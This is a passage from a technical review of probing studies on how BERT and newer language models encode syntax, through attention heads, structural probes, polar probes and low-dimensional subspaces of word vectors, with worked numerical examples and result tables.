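For each relation $r$, the second classifier has a list of 144 coefficients $w_r$ and a constant $b_r$. It gives a pair with attention vector $a$ the score

$$s_r(a) = w_r \cdot a + b_r$$

and names the relation with the highest score. The weight vector $w_r$ is the relation's direction. A specialist head is the special case in which only one of the 144 coefficients differs from zero, so that the direction runs along a single axis.

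A made-up example with three attention heads shows why other directions can be useful. Suppose that head A links objects to nearby verbs, head B links determiners to nouns, and head C links objects to distant verbs, with attention weights running from the dependent to its governor. Let the object direction be (1, 0, 1) and the determiner direction be (0, 1, 0), with both constants set to zero.

| Word pair | A | B | C | Object score | Determiner score |
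|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "pasta" and "cook" in "cook pasta" | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| "pasta" and "cook" in "cook some very fresh pasta" | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| "the" and "chef" in "the chef" | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

The classifier labels all three pairs correctly. Determiners have a specialist head, but objects need two heads. If the object direction were (1, 0, 0), the second pair would score 0.1 for both relations. If it were (0, 0, 1), the first pair would be labeled a determiner.

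The classifier learns only to distinguish relations from one another, so its object direction may not separate objects from unrelated pairs. In the example, two unrelated words with weights of (0.4, 0.1, 0.3) would get an object score of 0.7 and be classified as an object relation.

A direction with many non-zero coefficients also does not show that BERT spreads the relation over many attention heads. Suppose two heads always give identical weights. The coefficients (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5) then produce the same score for every pair, but their squares add up to 1 and 0.5, so L2 regularisation favours the even split and the probe tends to use both heads even when one would be enough.

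Coenen and colleagues conclude that attention matrices represent syntax, "with certain directions in space representing particular dependency relations". They infer this from the classifiers' success, but they don't examine the classifiers' weight vectors, check whether retraining produces the same ones, or alter BERT's attention along them. The experiment supports the claim that many common relations can be read linearly from the 144 attention weights. It does not show that each relation has one particular direction, much less that BERT computes anything along it.

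### Predicting governors from all attention heads

A parser has to find each word's governor among all the other words in the sentence, which is harder than naming a relation between two given words. Clark and colleagues trained two probes to do this. The simpler one, the attention-only probe, gives each candidate $i$ a probability of being the governor of word $j$:

$$p(i \mid j) \propto \exp\left(\sum_{k=1}^{144} w_k\,\alpha^k_{ij} + u_k\,\alpha^k_{ji}\right)$$

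Here $\alpha^k_{ij}$ is the weight from $i$ to $j$ in attention head $k$, and ∝ means the values are scaled to sum to 1 over all candidates. The probe uses the weights in both directions, so it has 288 coefficients, which must be the same for every relation. In the example above, the coefficients might have to be (1, 1, 1), so the determiner specialist's weights would interfere with predicting the governor of an object.

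This interference may be modest, because attention heads seem able to be inactive. In head 8-10, which specializes in grammatical objects, words other than nouns give most of their weight to the artificial token that ends a stretch of text. Clark and colleagues suspect that this works as a "no-op", an instruction to do nothing. That token isn't a candidate governor, so an inactive head adds almost nothing to any candidate's score.

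Their second probe, attention-and-words, adjusts the coefficients to the two words in question:

$$p(i \mid j) \propto \exp\left(\sum_{k=1}^{144} W_k (v_i \oplus v_j)\,\alpha^k_{ij} + U_k (v_i \oplus v_j)\,\alpha^k_{ji}\right)$$

The vectors $v_i$ and $v_j$ come from GloVe, an older system that gives each word one vector regardless of context. ⊕ joins them end to end, and the learned rows $W_k$ and $U_k$ turn the result into two coefficients for attention head $k$. For "the" and "cat", the probe can rely mostly on head 8-11, which specializes in determiners.

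Clark and colleagues tested both probes on the Penn Treebank:

| Method | UAS (%) |
|---|---|
| Next word to the right | 26 |
| Attention and words, BERT with random weights | 30 |
| Word distances and GloVe vectors, no attention | 58 |
| Attention only | 61 |
| Attention and words | 77 |

The 61% score is the best evidence in this table that syntax is spread over many attention heads. The best single head scored 34.5%, so a weighted sum of all the heads gains more than 26 points without any information about what the words are.

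The random-weight model keeps BERT's trained word and position vectors and randomizes all its other weights. The attention-and-words probe scores only 30% on this model, which shows that it can't learn to parse from the treebank and GloVe alone, since it can use the word vectors only to reweight attention. A more informative comparison is with a small neural network that is given the words and the distances between them but has no access to BERT, which scores 58%. The attention-and-words probe scores 19 points higher than this network when applied to BERT. The attention-only probe scores just 3 points higher, though even that is remarkable given that it doesn't use the words.

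Ren, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Semantic Induction Heads to Understand In-Context Learning*, trained the attention-and-words probe on InternLM2-1.8B, a newer left-to-right model. The probe found the governors of 52% of tokens, well below BERT's 77%, but they trained it on only 200 short sequences and took the correct answers from an automatic parser.

Ren and colleagues also measured how much each head's attention to a governor raises the model's probability of producing the dependent. About ten of the 384 attention heads stood out for objects, while the effect for subjects was spread more widely. This fits the BERT results, in which objects have a good specialist head and subjects don't. The spread also seems to differ between models. *Separating Syntax from Language* (2026) tested translation by replacing the outputs of individual attention heads. In Llama 3 and Aya Expanse,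 the choice of sentence structure depended mainly on one head, while in mGPT several contributed.

### Whether word vectors hold more syntax than attention

Clark and colleagues compare their 77% with the 80% that Hewitt and Manning's structural probe scores on BERT's word vectors. They suggest from this that "there is not much more syntactic information" in the vectors than in the attention maps.

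They warn that the scores are not directly comparable. The structural probe uses a single layer of BERT, while theirs uses all 12. The structural probe is also scored by UUAS, which is more lenient than the UAS used for theirs. The difference in metric favours the structural probe, so if anything it helps their argument.

A bigger problem is that 16 of the 77 points depend on GloVe vectors, which come from outside BERT. Including them is defensible, because BERT's word vectors also encode word identity, which helps the structural probe. But the comparison is then about attention combined with word identity. The attention maps alone score 61%, 19 points below the structural probe.

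In theory, the word vectors should also contain at least as much syntax as the attention weights, because BERT computes each layer's weights from the vectors entering that layer, using the model's matrices. Attention can't contain syntax that is absent from the vectors in every layer, but it can make some of that syntax easier to read. A probe's score measures only what that probe extracted, so attention and the vectors can get similar scores even if they contain different amounts of syntax.

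Htut and colleagues tested single attention heads and concluded nearly the opposite, that attention weights "may not reveal much of the syntactic knowledge" that such models have. The disagreement is smaller than it sounds because they never trained a probe on all the heads together, and the jump from 34.5% to 61% shows how much a search for one good head can miss.

Some of the relations that are hardest to recover from attention are also among the hardest for structural probes. Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*, scored structural probes on each relation in BERT-base and four other models. Adverbial clauses scored near the bottom, as they do in the attention probe. Relations were harder to recover when the two words were far apart and when the governors were very diverse. Vigneaux and colleagues conjecture that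 attention heads have difficulty linking dependents to governors whose vectors point in many different directions.

Passive auxiliaries are an exception to this pattern. They are among the easiest links to recover from word vectors, but the attention probe labels only half of them correctly. The difference may come from the tasks, since attaching "was" to "praised" is easier than telling a passive auxiliary from an ordinary one.

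### Averaging a few attention heads per relation

Limisiewicz and colleagues combined attention heads without training any coefficients. For each relation and each direction, they ranked BERT-base's attention heads by accuracy on the sentences used for selection. They then considered the attention heads in that order, adding one to the group if averaging its matrix with the others improved accuracy. A group could have at most four attention heads, and a new one could replace an earlier one. As a direction in the space of attention heads, each group is a weight vector with up to four equal coefficients and zeros elsewhere.

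Averaging heads helped most with relations that no single head captures well. Accuracy in finding a verb's subject from the verb's row of weights rose from 62.7% to 76.0%. Accuracy in finding a noun that modifies another noun, from the modified noun's row, rose from 41.5% to 54.7%. For adjectives, accuracy was already 90.6% and rose to 93.8%. Most of the improvement came from adding a second head, and averaging more than four brought no significant further benefit. Most relations therefore seem to need only a few heads, so "spread over many heads" may be an overstatement for them.

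To build whole trees, Limisiewicz and colleagues first merged the two directions for each relation into one matrix. For each pair of words, they took the largest value in any relation's matrix and noted which relation it came from. They then extracted a maximum spanning tree, taking the root from the treebank. Because these trees were labelled, they could report a labelled attachment score (LAS) as well as the UAS.

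| Method | Attention heads used | UAS (%) | LAS (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right-branching baseline | none | 35.5 | – |
| One attention head per relation and direction | 15 | 37.4 | 9.5 |
| Up to four per relation and direction, chosen on 20 sentences | 36 | 43.6 | 14.5 |
| Up to four per direction, same group for all relations | 8 | 51.2 | – |
| Up to four per relation and direction | 48 | 52.0 | 21.7 |

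Except in the third row, they used 1,000 sentences to choose the attention heads. Going from one head to four raises the UAS by about 15 points, which is good evidence for combining heads. But giving each relation its own group of heads adds only 0.8 points over using the same eight heads for every relation, so distinguishing between relations hardly helps to find governors.

The method finds 52.0% of governors but has an LAS of 21.7%, so it names the correct relation for only about two in five of the words it attaches correctly. Coenen and colleagues' classifier named the correct relation for 71.9% of related pairs. The two figures come from different treebanks and lists of relations, but a likely reason for the gap is that the averaging method compares raw values across relations, so a group that tends to produce large weights will be chosen too often. A trained classifier can correct for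 this by adjusting its coefficients and constants.

Limisiewicz and colleagues repeated the experiment with multilingual BERT in nine languages. Accuracy here is the average over relations that don't involve whole clauses, and its baseline is positional. The UAS baseline is a left- or right-branching tree, whichever scores higher.

| Language | Accuracy baseline (%) | Accuracy (%) | UAS baseline (%) | UAS (%) |
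|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 52.8 | 73.2 | 35.5 | 51.0 |
| German | 42.3 | 72.9 | 32.9 | 45.5 |
| French | 50.6 | 72.8 | 34.7 | 48.3 |
| Czech | 44.3 | 69.7 | 34.0 | 40.1 |
| Finnish | 55.6 | 77.0 | 35.5 | 45.8 |
| Indonesian | 47.0 | 64.2 | 29.7 | 36.9 |
| Turkish | 60.0 | 68.0 | 38.8 | 29.3 |
| Korean | 41.8 | 32.4 | 49.3 | 28.8 |
| Japanese | 56.9 | 69.5 | 35.9 | 39.0 |

The method clearly beats the baselines in the first six languages. It does poorly in the last three, where the verb comes at the end of the sentence. In Turkish and Korean, its trees are worse than simple chains. Limisiewicz and colleagues suggest that multilingual BERT was trained on less text in these languages, but they didn't test this.

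Some attention heads served the same relation in several languages. The heads for subjects tended to be similar across languages, except in Japanese. For adjectives, the French group shared two attention heads with the German group, although most French adjectives follow their noun and German ones come before it. This overlap is some evidence for a grammatical pattern that doesn't depend on word order, but it is weakened by the fact that a few very frequent French adjectives, such as "petit" and "grand", also come before the noun.

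### Distances between attention heads

Some researchers compare whole attention matrices without reference to a treebank. Clark and colleagues did this with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how much two sets of shares differ. For two rows of attention weights $P$ and $Q$ with average $M = (P+Q)/2$, it is

$$JS(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_w P(w)\ln\frac{P(w)}{M(w)} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_w Q(w)\ln\frac{Q(w)}{M(w)}$$

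The Jensen-Shannon divergence between two attention rows is 0 when the rows are identical and ln 2, or about 0.69, when no word gets weight in both. If one attention head distributes a word's attention as (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) and another as (0.1, 0.1, 0.8), the average is (0.1, 0.45, 0.45) and the divergence is 0.31.

Clark and colleagues added up these values over all tokens in their data for each of BERT-base's 10,296 pairs of attention heads. They then used multidimensional scaling to place the heads as points on a flat map, with distances that match the calculated ones as closely as possible. Heads with similar behaviour formed several clear clusters, and heads in the same layer often lay close together.

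This similarity surprised them, because earlier work had found that translation models improve when training pushes attention heads to differ. One explanation they offer is attention dropout, a training technique that randomly sets some attention weights to zero and may encourage the model to learn redundant heads. A linear probe's coefficients are also hard to interpret when attention heads are similar. *VTrans* (2024) includes the same kind of map for a BERT with half of its attention heads removed, including repetitive ones, and the remaining heads behaved less alike.

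Clusters of this kind may have nothing to do with grammar. *How Far Does BERT Look At* (Guan, Leng and Li, 2020) describes each of BERT-large's 384 attention heads with 21 numbers for how much weight it gives to the word itself, to words at various distances, and to punctuation and artificial tokens. The heads fell into four stable groups. One attends mostly to nearby words, one attends broadly, one favours punctuation and artificial tokens, and one mixes the last two patterns. An attention head that specialises in objects and one that always picks the previous word could easily fall into the same group.

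The divergence can also reveal structure within a sentence by comparing the rows of neighbouring words in one attention matrix, since words in the same phrase may attend to similar places. *Have Attention Heads in BERT Learned Constituency Grammar?* (2021) describes an algorithm that splits a sentence where neighbouring rows differ most and then repeats this on each part. If the four differences in "the chef cooked fresh pasta" were 0.1, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the algorithm would first separate "the chef" from "cooked fresh pasta", and then "cooked" from "fresh pasta".

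Limisiewicz and Mareček report in their survey that Kim and colleagues applied such measures to nine models. Attention generally produced better phrase trees than word vectors did. But the best F1 score, which combines precision and recall over phrases, was 40.1%, from the model XLNet.

### Attention matrices as graphs

Topological data analysis describes the overall shape of data, such as which points connect and whether there are loops. *Acceptability Judgements via Examining the Topology of Attention Maps* (Cherniavskii, Tulchinskii and colleagues, 2022) applies it to attention by treating each matrix as a graph, with tokens as points and attention weights as link strengths. The paper tests whether the graph's shape can be used to tell whether a sentence is grammatical.

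For example, in the matrix for "chefs cook pasta" from the first section, the method keeps the larger of the two weights for each pair of words: 0.844 for "cook" and "pasta", 0.665 for "chefs" and "cook", and 0.114 for "chefs" and "pasta". Subtracting these from 1 gives distances of 0.156, 0.335 and 0.886. A threshold then rises from zero, and each pair is linked when the threshold reaches its distance. The three words start out separate. At 0.156, "cook" and "pasta" join, and at 0.335, "chefs" joins them. The third link, at 0.886, is between "chefs" and "pasta", which are already connected through "cook".

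The lengths 0.156 and 0.335 are part of the graph's "barcode", and their average, 0.246, is one of the features Cherniavskii and colleagues use. They also count links, connected groups and loops at several thresholds, and measure how close each matrix is to simple patterns such as attention to the next token.

The two links that joined the words happen to form the correct parse of the sentence, apart from direction. But the average depends only on the links' lengths, so swapping "chefs" and "pasta" in the graph would not change the feature.

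Cherniavskii and colleagues trained linear classifiers on these topological features to judge whether the sentences in CoLA are acceptable. They scored the classifiers with Matthews correlation, which is 0 for uninformative guesses and 1 for perfect ones. On sentences from new sources, a classifier on the output of BERT without fine-tuning scored 0.082, while one on the same model's topological features scored 0.420. After fine-tuning on CoLA, the gap almost closed, with BERT itself scoring 0.536 and the classifier on its features scoring 0.565.

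They also used BLiMP, a set of 67,000 English sentence pairs. Only one sentence in each pair is acceptable, as in "Whose hat should Tonya wear?" and "Whose should Tonya wear hat?". For each attention head, they took the sentence whose barcode had the shorter average bar as the head's prediction of which was acceptable. This method uses no classifier, and guessing would score 50%.

| Method, with BERT-base | Accuracy on BLiMP (%) |
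|---|---|
| Majority vote of all 144 attention heads | 64.8 |
| Best single attention head | 75.4 |
| Best single attention head for each grammatical phenomenon | 81.7 |
| Vote of a selected group | 84.3 |
| Word probabilities from BERT | 84.2 |
| Human judges | 88.6 |

A selected group of attention heads does better than a single head and much better than all 144 with equal votes. Like the other results, this indicates that grammatical information is neither confined to one head nor spread evenly across them. However, selecting the group requires labelled sentence pairs, and Cherniavskii and colleagues report the best of five runs, so the selected group's scores are somewhat inflated.

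Proskurina, Piontkovskaya and Artemova (2023) followed up on this work in English and Russian in *Can BERT eat RuCoLA?*. They added two features, one of which they hoped would reflect groups of subject, verb and object. With fine-tuned English BERT, the features raised the score from 0.634 to 0.726 on sentences from familiar sources, but the researchers had tuned their classifier on those same sentences. On sentences from new sources, the score fell slightly, from 0.561 to 0.556.

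A simpler description of the attention weights may work as well as topological features. AlMarri (2026), in *Zero-Dimensional Attention Topology for Linguistic Acceptability*, summarised each matrix of a fine-tuned BERT with four numbers: how widely the weights spread, how much weight tokens give themselves, how large the largest weights are, and how much the weights differ between the two directions. On CoLA sentences from new sources, these statistics scored 0.508, against 0.438 for features of the barcode. The difference is only just compatible with chance, and AlMarri tested a narrower set of topological features than the earlier studies did.

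AlMarri also proved that a sentence's length can be computed from its barcode features. Dividing the total length of the bars by their average length gives the number of bars, which is always one less than the number of tokens. In the example, 0.491 divided by 0.2455 is 2, so the sentence has three tokens. The features also discard some differences between one word's attention to another and the attention in the reverse direction. These differences matter for grammar because a governor and its dependent have different roles.

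AlMarri's four statistics and the average bar length do not record which words attend to which. Their success shows that attention patterns differ between acceptable and unacceptable sentences, but a classifier can detect that difference without identifying any subjects or objects.

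## The view that syntax lies in subspaces of the word vectors

Attention heads compute their weights from word vectors and add their results back to those vectors, so some researchers look for syntax in the vectors rather than in the attention weights. Each vector has 768 numbers, which also represent the word's identity, meaning and position. On this view, syntax therefore occupies a subspace, a limited set of directions in the 768-dimensional space, and the relation between two words depends on where their vectors lie relative to each other.

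### The structural probe

Hewitt and Manning tested whether BERT's word vectors contain whole parse trees. They defined the distance between two words in a tree as the number of links on the path between them. A companion article, *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, uses the example "The chef who ran to the store was out of food". "Store" comes right before "was" but is four links away from it in the tree. "Chef" is one link away from "was", though five words separate them in the sentence.

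Plain distances between word vectors reflect everything the vectors represent. The structural probe therefore multiplies each vector by a matrix $B$ with $k$ rows. Each row is a direction in the 768-dimensional space, and only differences along these directions count. Training looks for the matrix that minimises

$$\sum_{s}\frac{1}{|s|^2}\sum_{i,j}\Big|\,d_T(i,j)-\lVert B(h_i-h_j)\rVert^2\Big|$$

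where $s$ is a sentence of $|s|$ words, $d_T$ is the distance in the tree, and $h_i$ and $h_j$ are word vectors. Dividing by $|s|^2$ stops long sentences from dominating, since they have more pairs. One matrix has to serve all sentences, whatever the shape of their trees.

Suppose a trained probe gives these values for "chefs cook fresh pasta":

| Word pair | Tree distance | Squared distance after $B$ | Error |
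|---|---|---|---|
| "chefs", "cook" | 1 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| "cook", "pasta" | 1 | 1.4 | 0.4 |
| "fresh", "pasta" | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| "cook", "fresh" | 2 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| "chefs", "pasta" | 2 | 2.1 | 0.1 |
| "chefs", "fresh" | 3 | 2.7 | 0.3 |

The errors add up to 1.5. The formula counts each pair in both orders and divides by 16, so this sentence contributes 0.19 to the total. Prim's algorithm can then build a tree from the distances, as *A Non-Linear Structural Probe* (2021) describes. The algorithm starts from any word and repeatedly adds the shortest link between a connected word and an unconnected one. Starting from "chefs", it adds "cook" (1.2), then "pasta" (1.4), then "fresh" (0.9), which gives the correct tree even though every distance is slightly off.

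Distances have no direction, so Hewitt and Manning trained a second probe in which the squared length of a word's transformed vector should match its depth, the number of links between it and the root. The deeper of two linked words is the dependent, and the least deep word in the sentence is the root. They compared BERT with ELMo, an earlier model built from recurrent networks:

| Word vectors | UUAS (%) | Root found (%) |
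|---|---|---|
| None (each word linked to the next) | 48.9 | 2.9 |
| ELMo's input vectors with an untrained context layer | 59.8 | 64.4 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0 | 86.5 |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8 | 88.0 |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5 | 89.4 |

The 20-point lead over the untrained layer is good evidence that training put syntax into the vectors. Increasing $k$ beyond 64 or 128 brought no further gain, so a small part of the space is enough to recover the trees. This is the main reason to speak of a syntactic subspace. But Hewitt and Manning did not probe the remaining directions, which might contain much of the same information.

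The probe's strict geometry also puts it at a disadvantage in UUAS. *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser* compares it with a simple parser that has the same parameters. The parser had a higher UUAS in seven of nine languages, with a lead of 11.1 points in English. The parser's task is easier because, according to *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?* (2021), it only has to learn distances that produce the right spanning tree, whereas the structural probe has to fit the distance between every pair of words. A high UUAS is therefore weak evidence for the full geometry. Rank correlation between predicted and true distances tests the geometry more directly. BERT-base scores 0.85 on this measure, compared with 0.58 for the chain of neighbouring words.

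Researchers still use structural probes on newer models. *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (2026) trained them on 13 models and reported UUAS values of 56% to 67%. These are lower than BERT's, but they come from web text with a different annotation scheme.

### Why squared distances work

Hewitt and Manning found that squared distances fit parse trees considerably better than unsquared distances, but did not explain why. Coenen and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation.

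In "chefs often cook pasta", "cook" governs the other three words, so each of them is one link from "cook" and two links from the other dependents. If plain distances between the word vectors had to match these link counts, "cook" would have to lie exactly halfway along the straight line between "chefs" and "pasta", and also halfway between "chefs" and "often". "Pasta" and "often" would then be at the same point, although they should be 2 apart. Only trees that form a single chain avoid this problem.

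With squared distances, every tree fits. Put the root at the origin and place each other word one unit from its governor, in a new direction perpendicular to all those used so far:

- "cook": (0, 0, 0)
- "chefs": (1, 0, 0)
- "often": (0, 1, 0)
- "pasta": (0, 0, 1)

The squared distance between "chefs" and "pasta" is 1² + 1² = 2, as required. Adding "fresh" as a dependent of "pasta" requires a fourth coordinate. "Fresh" is then at (0, 0, 1, 1) and "chefs" is at (1, 0, 0, 0), so their squared distance is 3, the number of links between them. In general, the path between two words $m$ links apart consists of $m$ perpendicular unit steps, so by Pythagoras' theorem their squared distance is $m$. A tree of $n$ words needs $n-1$ dimensions, so 64 dimensions can represent the exact tree of a 65-word sentence.

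Coenen and colleagues also prove that no power below 2 works for every tree. Two dependents of the same governor are two links apart in the tree, so with a power of 1.5 their vectors must be $2^{1/1.5} \approx 1.59$ apart. Each is 1 away from the governor, so the unit vectors from the governor to the two dependents must have a dot product of about −0.26. But the pairwise dot products among $k$ unit vectors average at least $-1/(k-1)$, because the squared length of the vectors' sum can't be negative. For five dependents this bound is −0.25, so at least one pair must be closer than 1.59.

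For a power of 1.9, the same argument requires a governor with 28 dependents, which ordinary sentences don't have. Powers above 2 also work for every tree, but Coenen and colleagues know of no simple way to describe the resulting geometry. The theorems therefore explain why squaring is a natural choice, but they don't prove that English parse trees require a power of exactly 2.

A model doesn't need to coordinate the directions to come close to this geometry. In a space with many dimensions, randomly chosen directions are nearly perpendicular, so each word could simply take a random step from its governor. Suppose each of a step's $d$ coordinates is an independent normal variable with mean 0 and variance $1/d$. The difference between two words $m$ links apart is a sum of $m$ such steps, some with reversed signs, so each of its coordinates has variance $m/d$. Its squared length is $m/d$ times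 the sum of $d$ squared standard normal variables, and that sum has mean $d$ and variance $2d$. The squared distance therefore has mean $m$ and standard deviation

$$\frac{m}{d}\sqrt{2d} = m\sqrt{\frac{2}{d}}$$

Coenen and colleagues give $\sqrt{m/2k}$ instead, without defining $k$ in the theorem. If $k$ is the number of dimensions, their value is too small by a factor of $2\sqrt{m}$. The difference matters in small subspaces. For words four links apart, the correct spread is 0.18 in 1,024 dimensions but 0.71 in 64, so random steps approximate a tree well in the larger space but only roughly in the smaller one.

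BERT's geometry deviates systematically from an exact tree, in which every link would have a squared length of 1. In BERT-large, after the structural probe's transformation, the average squared length of a link ranges from about 1.2 for particles and adverbial clauses to 2.5 for passive auxiliaries. Random steps would not produce such large differences between averages. Coenen and colleagues suggest that BERT represents something quantitative that dependency grammar leaves out. The probe's training may also contribute, since linked words make up only a tenth of the pairs in a 20-word sentence, and the probe may stretch links to fit the longer distances. Vigneaux and colleagues found passive auxiliaries among the easiest relations to recover, so a long link isn't necessarily hard to find.

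### A subspace for word senses

If syntax takes up only some directions, others might carry meaning. Coenen and colleagues looked for directions that distinguish the senses of a word, such as a dog's "bark" and a tree's "bark". They averaged BERT-base's final-layer vectors for each sense in an annotated corpus and assigned each new occurrence to the nearest average. This method scored 71.1, against 64.8 for always choosing the most common sense.

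They then trained a linear map to bring occurrences with the same sense closer together and push different senses apart. As a control, they used random matrices of the same size:

| Dimensions kept | Trained map (%) | Random map (%) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 71.26 | 70.74 | 0.52 |
| 512 | 71.52 | 70.51 | 1.01 |
| 256 | 71.29 | 69.92 | 1.37 |
| 128 | 71.21 | 69.56 | 1.65 |
| 64 | 70.19 | 68.00 | 2.19 |
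| 32 | 68.01 | 64.62 | 3.39 |
| 16 | 65.34 | 61.01 | 4.33 |

The trained map scores 71.21% with a sixth of the dimensions, but 128 random directions do almost as well, since random projections roughly preserve the distances between points. The only evidence for a special semantic subspace is the gap between the trained and random scores, which is small at 128 dimensions. It widens to 4.33 points at 16, where even the trained map is barely better than choosing the most common sense. These gaps show that some directions are better than average for telling senses apart, but they don't show that a subspace contains word meaning. Coenen and colleagues don't report the more direct test of removing the trained map's 128 directions and seeing whether the other 640 still distinguish the senses.

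Joining two sentences that use the same word in different senses raised the share of words that lay closer to the wrong sense from 2.43% to 8.23%. The trained map also helped only slightly here, as the share still rose from 2.27% to 7.31%.

Coenen and colleagues conjecture that sense and syntax occupy separate subspaces. Their evidence comes from the product of the sense probe's matrix and the structural probe's, with one of the two transposed. The product's singular values, which measure how strongly a matrix stretches space along its main directions, fell to zero faster than those of either matrix alone. The researchers take this as a sign that the two probes are orthogonal.

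This evidence is weak, because two identical probes would produce a similar pattern. If a matrix has singular values of 1, 0.5 and 0.1, multiplying it by its own transpose gives a matrix with singular values of 1, 0.25 and 0.01, which fall faster than the originals. If the subspaces were perpendicular, the product's singular values would all be zero, so their size matters more than how quickly they fall. A comparison with random subspaces would show whether the values are unusually small.

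### Clusters of relations in multilingual BERT

The structural probe is trained on which words are linked, but not on the names of the relations between them. Chi, Hewitt and Manning (2020), in *Finding Universal Grammatical Relations in Multilingual BERT*, therefore used it to test whether the model distinguishes relations on its own. For each link, they subtracted the dependent's transformed vector from the governor's. Training pushes the length of this difference towards 1 but does not constrain its direction, so any grouping by direction must come from the model's vectors.

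The probe works in the 11 languages tested. Its UUAS averaged 76.8%, against 52.9% on a copy of multilingual BERT with randomised context layers and 47.9% for a baseline that links each word to the next. A probe trained on the other ten languages still averaged 70.4% on the eleventh, so the languages seem to share much of their syntactic subspace.

French adjectives can come before or after the noun, so they are a good test of whether this subspace depends on word order. A probe trained on German, where adjectives always came before the noun in the data, found 93.2% of the links for French adjectives before the noun and 90.0% for those after it.

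When Chi and colleagues plotted the differences in two dimensions, they formed clusters that largely matched the labels of Universal Dependencies, and the same relation in different languages usually fell into the same cluster. Subjects and direct objects were separate. Some of the other groupings differ from the treebank's:

- Adjectives before the noun and adjectives after it formed two clusters.
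- Indirect objects were in the same cluster as direct objects.
- Determiners split into definite articles, indefinite articles, possessives and demonstratives.
- Phrases such as "in the morning" tended to cluster with subjects near the start of a sentence and with objects elsewhere.

The last grouping reflects word order more than grammar. The split between adjectives is compatible with the German probe's success, because that probe uses the length of the difference, while the clusters reflect its direction.

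The clusters suggest relation-specific directions, but Chi and colleagues assessed them only by eye. They made the final reduction to two dimensions with t-SNE, which keeps similar points together but can distort the overall layout. When they used principal component analysis for this step instead, they saw no significant trends. Parts of speech may also explain part of the result, because a noun's vector minus an article's would differ from a verb's minus a noun's even if BERT represented only parts of speech.

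### Distance for links, angle for relations

Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2024), in *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models*, turned the idea of one direction per relation into a training objective. In their polar probe, the distance between two transformed word vectors indicates whether the words are linked, and the direction from one to the other indicates the relation. The probe adds a second term to the structural probe's objective:

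$$\mathcal{L}_A = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{s,s'}\big(\cos(Bs,\,Bs')-\delta_{s,s'}\big)^2$$

Here $s$ and $s'$ are the vector differences for two links, $N$ is the number of pairs of links, and $\delta_{s,s'}$ is 1 if the links have the same relation and 0 otherwise. The term is smallest when the differences are parallel for links with the same relation and perpendicular for links with different relations. To name a new link's relation, the probe picks the one whose average direction is most nearly parallel to the link's vector difference. The sign of the cosine between them shows which word is the governor.

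Diego-Simón and colleagues measured how often two links of the same type are more nearly parallel than two links of different types. By chance, this would happen 50% of the time. The polar probe scored 95%, the structural probe 74%, and vectors from a randomly initialised model 50%. Untransformed word vectors scored 80%, probably because words of the same class lie close together. The structural probe's subspace therefore distinguishes relations less well than the full space, which is a reason for caution about the clusters in multilingual BERT.

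On whole trees, the polar probe reached a labelled attachment score of 70.2% with BERT-large, 62.9% with Llama 2 and 60.6% with Mistral, all at layer 16. It did best with about 128 dimensions. Averaging up to four attention heads per relation and direction gave BERT-base only 21.7%, although that method had far less training data and no learned coefficients. Diego-Simón and colleagues report that their single map performs similarly to an earlier linear probe from *Probing for Labeled Dependency Trees* (2022), which uses separate maps for distances and labels.

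These results are strong evidence that a linear probe can read syntactic relations from pairs of word vectors. They don't show that BERT itself represents different relations in perpendicular directions, because the probe is trained to make these directions perpendicular, and a linear map can do so even when the original directions aren't.

The two parts of the objective also conflict. In an exact tree, all links are perpendicular, but the polar probe is trained to make links of the same type parallel. In "fresh hot pasta", both adjectives would be one step from "pasta" in the same direction and so land on the same point, although they are two links apart. In "the chef cooked the pasta", the two articles would have a squared distance of 2 instead of 4, but the spanning tree would still be correct. This may help explain why the polar probe can label relations without losing much accuracy on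 links. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues, 2025) found that both kinds of probe do worse on distant words.

### How many dimensions a feature needs

Hernandez and Andreas (2021), in *The Low-Dimensional Linear Geometry of Contextualized Word Representations*, searched for the smallest subspace that carries a given feature. They projected word vectors onto $d$ dimensions, trained a small neural network on the result, and took the smallest $d$ that came within five percentage points of the best accuracy. They also ran control tasks with arbitrary labels. For BERT-base's layer 8, they found:

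| Task | Accuracy (%) | Dimensions | Control accuracy (%) | Control dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 88 | 7 | 75 | 256 |
| Relation between two linked words | 90 | 5 | 25 | 64 |
| Governor of a word | 81 | 13 | 71 | 12 |

The contrast with the controls is convincing for parts of speech and relation labels. Finding governors takes at least as many dimensions as its control, so the low number of dimensions may have nothing to do with syntax. Hernandez and Andreas suspect that this control is too easy because it has only three possible labels.

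Five dimensions can be enough to distinguish 45 relations because the network receives five numbers for each of the two words and can draw curved boundaries between relations. Linear classifiers did slightly worse. All the relations share these five dimensions, so the result does not show that each has its own subspace. The number of dimensions needed depends on the task. The structural probe benefits from 64 or more, partly because representing a tree exactly takes a new dimension for every link.

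Some subspaces are nested. In several layers, the directions that distinguish kinds of verb, such as past and present tense, lie within the subspace for parts of speech and take up about half of it. These directions are spread across many neurons. When Hernandez and Andreas could only keep or drop whole neurons, they needed more than half of the 768.

They also tested whether BERT uses such subspaces. They masked the subject or the verb in sentences such as "The author that the senators hurt is okay", then removed a few dimensions from the masked word's final-layer vector. Removing the four dimensions that distinguish kinds of noun reduced BERT's preference for "author" over "authors" but had little effect on its choice of verb. Removing three verb dimensions reduced its preference for the correct verb but had little effect on its choice of noun. After the noun dimensions were removed, BERT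 still gave nouns a total probability of 0.82 in the subject position, compared with 0.85 before.

Changing the subspace changed the predictions in a specific way, which shows more than that the information can be read from it. But these dimensions distinguish word forms rather than relations between words, and the change was made just before the output. The result doesn't show whether earlier layers use these dimensions to work out which noun is the subject.

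### Separating syntax from meaning

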